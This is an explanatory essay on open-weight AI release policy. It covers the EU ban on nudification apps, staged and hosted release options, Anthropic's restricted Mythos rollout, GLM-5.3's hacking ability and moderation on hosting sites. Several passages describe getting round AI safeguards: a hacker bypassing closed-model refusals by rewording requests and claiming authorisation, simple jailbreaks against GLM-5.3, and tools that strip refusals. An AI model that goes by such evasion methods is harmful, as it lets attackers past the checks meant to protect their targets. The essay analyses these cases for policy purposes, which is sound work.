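Hosting sites can make a difference when they enforce a clear rule. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site that were designed to produce realistic images of minors. Models designed to produce images of adult women still flourished on Civitai, because its rules mainly restricted the sample pictures on display and left room for the models themselves. Banning a few of the most active uploaders could also have removed a fair number of models, since one account was responsible for 975 of the celebrity models.

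Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create sexual or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The main target is nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The ban covers providers whose systems are intended to create such material, and those whose systems lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

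A nudification app clearly falls under this ban, but an open-weight image model is a harder case. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to banned practices. But if a developer publishes a model with a filter that users can delete in a minute, a regulator would have to decide whether deleting it is a significant modification, and whether the filter was ever an adequate safeguard. The Act also treats a model as a component of an AI system, so it is arguable whether the ban covers weights published on their own. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027.

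People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers under the Act, so running an altered model at home is a matter for criminal law. Shultz and colleagues had urged the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. They also want search engines, app stores and payment companies to stop supporting the sites involved.

British law prohibits adapting a model to make child abuse images or sharing such a model, and developing one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). In March 2026, the IWF knew of no US federal law that explicitly criminalized such models.

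The EU ban will probably reduce casual abuse more than abuse by committed offenders who already have their own models. Nudification apps need customers, advertising and payments, which authorities can disrupt, and the South Korean arrests suggest that many offenders are teenagers who would struggle to make these images without an easy tool.

### Certain harm and extreme harm

Developers of image models can be nearly certain that some people will use an unfiltered release to abuse others, whereas developers worried about biological weapons have to act on forecasts of an outbreak that may never happen. That near-certainty is a good reason to act now, but it does not make the total harm greater than that of a pandemic. Harm from images also accumulates gradually, so holding back a better video model for six months would spare some victims even if a rival then published something similar. A single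 release that enabled an epidemic could do irreparable damage before anyone could respond.

The remedies also differ from those for biological risks, where a developer may have to withhold a generally useful model because nobody can be sure that filtering has removed enough. An image developer can usually leave out sexual content without giving up much, and it would be reasonable to expect the developer to do this before publishing any weights. The case for withholding is strongest for a video generator that is clearly better than those already available and whose developer has not left out sexual content. If the filtering in such a model turned out to be easy to undo, the case would extend to filtered versions. None of this is a reason to withhold a language model that cannot make images.

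## What does restricting release achieve when others publish?

A developer who holds back a dangerous model cannot stop a rival from publishing one that can do much the same. In 2026, it took less than five months for this to happen to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. The value of holding back a model depends on how long it stays ahead and what people do with that time.

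### Between publishing and closing

In 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at a middle course between releasing a model in full and withholding it. It published GPT-2 in four stages, from a small version in February to the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, and watched for misuse between stages. In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two young researchers from Brown University trained and published a replica of it.

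The table shows the main options today.

| Form of release | What the developer keeps | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Time to watch for misuse and stop before the last stage | Early use of the best version |
| Vetted access | Monitoring, and a choice of users | Privacy, and any access at all for people the developer has not approved |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The weights, and a view of what users train the model on | The ability to inspect the model or run it on their own machines |
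| Part of the model on the developer's servers | The power to switch the model off | Speed, and use without a connection |
| Full publication | No control over copies | Nothing |

A developer can combine restricted and open release. According to Axios, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights.

A developer can offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before releasing the weights or as a permanent substitute for releasing them. In a trial, as Casper and colleagues point out, the developer will usually let people train the model on whatever they like, because the purpose is to learn what they would do with the weights. A permanent service has to block harmful training data, which gives attackers a reason to disguise it, and nobody has found a reliable way to detect disguised data.

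A developer can keep part of a model back, so that the user's computer runs some layers and the developer's servers run the rest. The downloaded part is useless by itself, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. This is easy when both the hidden part and the model are small, and researchers don't know how much harder it gets with size. The arrangement is also slow, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token needs a round trip to the server. If each round trip took a twentieth of a second, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer.

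Casper and colleagues also consider locking a model to secure chips and publishing it in encrypted form, but they expect both to suit only niche uses. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b. The practical alternatives to publishing a frontier model are therefore mostly forms of hosting.

### Who received Claude Mythos

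Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The company reasoned that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. The AI company WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them.

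On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people.

Anthropic has since offered its most capable models in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, for vetted users, and Fable 5.2, for everyone, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made very little difference to ordinary scientists on these tasks. A developer can keep the two versions separate only while it hosts the model, because anyone with Fable's weights could turn it into Mythos.

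Users of hosted models can also lose access because of decisions that neither they nor the developer made. The US order of June 12 barred access by foreign nationals, even inside the United States, and led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get past the models' safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former government legal adviser, describes the controls as unprecedented.

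On June 26 the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored Fable 5 worldwide. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

### What the head start bought

In its June announcement, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the first open-weight one, GLM-5.3, in late August, less than three months later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview for Anthropic. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). That difference could easily be due to chance. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control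 of the target program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous. However, Fasano and colleagues report that US government testers at CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The delay from April to late August let defenders find many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Progress was much slower in the over 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, which volunteers often maintain.

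| Stage reached by May 22 | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| People checked the finding | 1,752 |
| They confirmed a serious flaw | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance puts confirmed repairs at 97 out of 1,596, or 6%. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Schneier finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check it. Schneier also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

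The May figures probably understate what the delay achieved. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers up to 90 days before making it public. For a flaw reported on May 22, that period ended on August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Maintainers therefore had the full 90 days to deal with every flaw in the table's last two rows, though the figures do not show how many used that time. They had less time for flaws reported in July. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes as fast as the reports arrived.

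Flaws also remained after the head start. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. According to Vonk, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The delay thus gave maintainers time to repair widely used software, but did less for organisations that must wait for somebody else to supply or install a repair. A longer delay would have helped more, since there were too few people to check and fix flaws. Z.ai's own two-week delay was much too short by this measure. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos had found, so a flaw found on the first day would have been fixed just as Z.ai released the weights, before most users could install the repair.

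### Is one developer's restraint pointless?

Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail, and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on their desk. His main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The hacker gave vague instructions and said the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations in total, and the hacker got round each one by rewording the request.

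The example is good evidence that a hosted model with ordinary safeguards offers little protection against hacking. It is weaker evidence against vetted access, since a stranger with no security job would have had trouble getting approval for Mythos. Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it wants. If so, withholding a model does little to stop such teams, but it may hold back people like this hacker, who are far more numerous and gain more from AI help.

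Saxe opposes restriction because defenders should gain more than attackers from a model that both have. Defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe wants the best closed models to be widely available under close monitoring, and wants American companies to publish more open weights. Saxe expects that attackers will not rely heavily on closed models, because developers would watch and block them. But the hacker in Addis Ababa relied on closed models and met almost no resistance.

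Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without using it. This lowers the marginal risk of publishing a model like Mythos, but it equally lowers the value of Anthropic's head start to defenders.

How much one developer's restraint achieves depends on how many others could publish. Suppose n other developers can each build a comparable model, and each has an independent chance p of publishing it in any given month. The chance that none of them has done so after t months is

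(1 − p)ⁿᵗ

With five such developers and a monthly chance of 10%, the probability that a five-month delay holds is 7%. It rises to 35% with two developers, or to 28% if a shared norm halves the monthly chance for all five. These figures are invented, and real developers influence one another, but they suggest why restraint achieves more when few developers are capable and when the others expect to exercise it too. Publishing a model also increases n, because other developers can build on the weights.

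Release norms have been weak so far. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss to test it before release, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability and presented no comparable tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous, and proposes tiers of openness in which more capable models must pass stricter tests before release. Z.ai's short delay and DeepSeek's brief, since-deleted policy suggest that Chinese developers see some need for such rules, but neither is a firm commitment.

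By October 6, weeks after GLM-5.3's publication, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this point from Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models. It gave some comfort to those who think the danger is exaggerated, but investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. By the end of the month, after a run of critical flaws that some people called Black October, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering his view of the risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. That run does not settle the matter either, because defenders with AI models also produce waves of disclosures.

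Restraint by one developer is therefore useful, but only temporarily. A delay of a few months helps a good deal when someone has a list of flaws and the staff to repair them. The benefit is small if a rival's model is weeks away or defenders have no plan for the time.

### Who bears the cost

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. By June it had given about 200 organisations access, at most one in 1,000 of the estimated total. It has since expanded a separate verification programme, through which other security teams can apply for access.

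Choosing partners whose failure would hurt the most people is a sensible way to ration access, but it leaves out small organisations by design. A clinic in Nairobi that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's repairs without having access to Mythos. If the clinic also depends on a booking system that a local firm wrote, nobody in the programme is likely to check it. With a downloaded model, the firm could check the system itself, if it could afford the hardware.

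Poorer countries also have less say over a hosted service. When the US government partly relaxed its June order, only American institutions regained access at first. *Beyond the Binary* cites a report by GitHub, a code-sharing site, that found a surge in AI project contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which GitHub credits indirectly to open tools. The evidence is weak, but people who cannot count on an American company's approval have an obvious reason to prefer a model they can keep.

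Restrictions hinder security researchers even in rich countries. More than 100 of them objected that the June shutdown was hampering legitimate defence, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). When Hugging Face was breached, it turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American frontier models had blocked its requests, Axios reports. Vetting could have solved that problem only if Hugging Face had obtained approval before the emergency. Approved users also give up some privacy, since Anthropic keeps what they send to Mythos for 30 days by default.

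The provider of a hosted model can also change its terms at any time, which can end honest research that depends on the model. Martin reports that in December 2026, Anthropic said it would stop all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption, after reports that the US National Security Agency had pressed AI companies to curb such research.

### What the rules cover

Governments regulate closed models more closely than open-weight ones in some respects, although closed models are easier to correct. The EU AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than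 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

Özcan and colleagues note that because published models are hard to monitor, a voluntary code of practice emphasizes safeguards before release and warnings to the companies that build on the models. However, tampering can undo many of those safeguards.

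American arrangements are mostly voluntary. A White House framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reported that it did not cover open models at the time. DW reported that OpenAI was asked to limit its closed GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In December 2026, Reuters reported that six American companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These commitments do not cover the Chinese companies that publish the leading open-weight models.

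Congress has worried more about where open models come from. The Republican chairs of two House committees warned in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were building on Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record describes their report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models instead. This might reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, and it would add American models to the supply.

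China could do more to slow publication, since its companies publish most of the capable models. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Read literally, the draft could still require a licence for a model not yet published, which would give officials a chance to delay its release. But the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable, so the draft looks more like a way to keep the option of delaying releases than a plan to use it.

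### Hosting sites

Most users get open-weight models from a few websites, which can refuse to host them. The largest, Hugging Face, forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version without safeguards, under a less explicit name, and that other accounts openly offered models for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others. A rule about what a model is "designed" for is easy to evade, because an uploader can change the description without changing the weights.

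A ban on every model without refusals would be easier to enforce, but it would also affect the defenders who need such models. The developer of one tool for removing refusals says the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different. His point is persuasive when applied to people without technical skill. It matters less for GLM-5.3, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

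The number of models is a further difficulty. Casper and colleagues note that hosts struggle to find those that break their rules. In November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public collections of model files on Hugging Face and found five that contained a hidden program for taking over the user's computer. Hugging Face disabled them, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a copy of one was still available on another site. Such a program leaves recognisable traces in a file, but a host would have to run each model to find out whether it would help with an attack.

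For the largest models, companies that rent out computers may be better able to control who uses them than the sites that host the weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even at one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of four 80-gigabyte chips and leave no room for the other data needed to run the model. Few individuals own such equipment, so many would-be users have to rent it from a company that can ask who they are.
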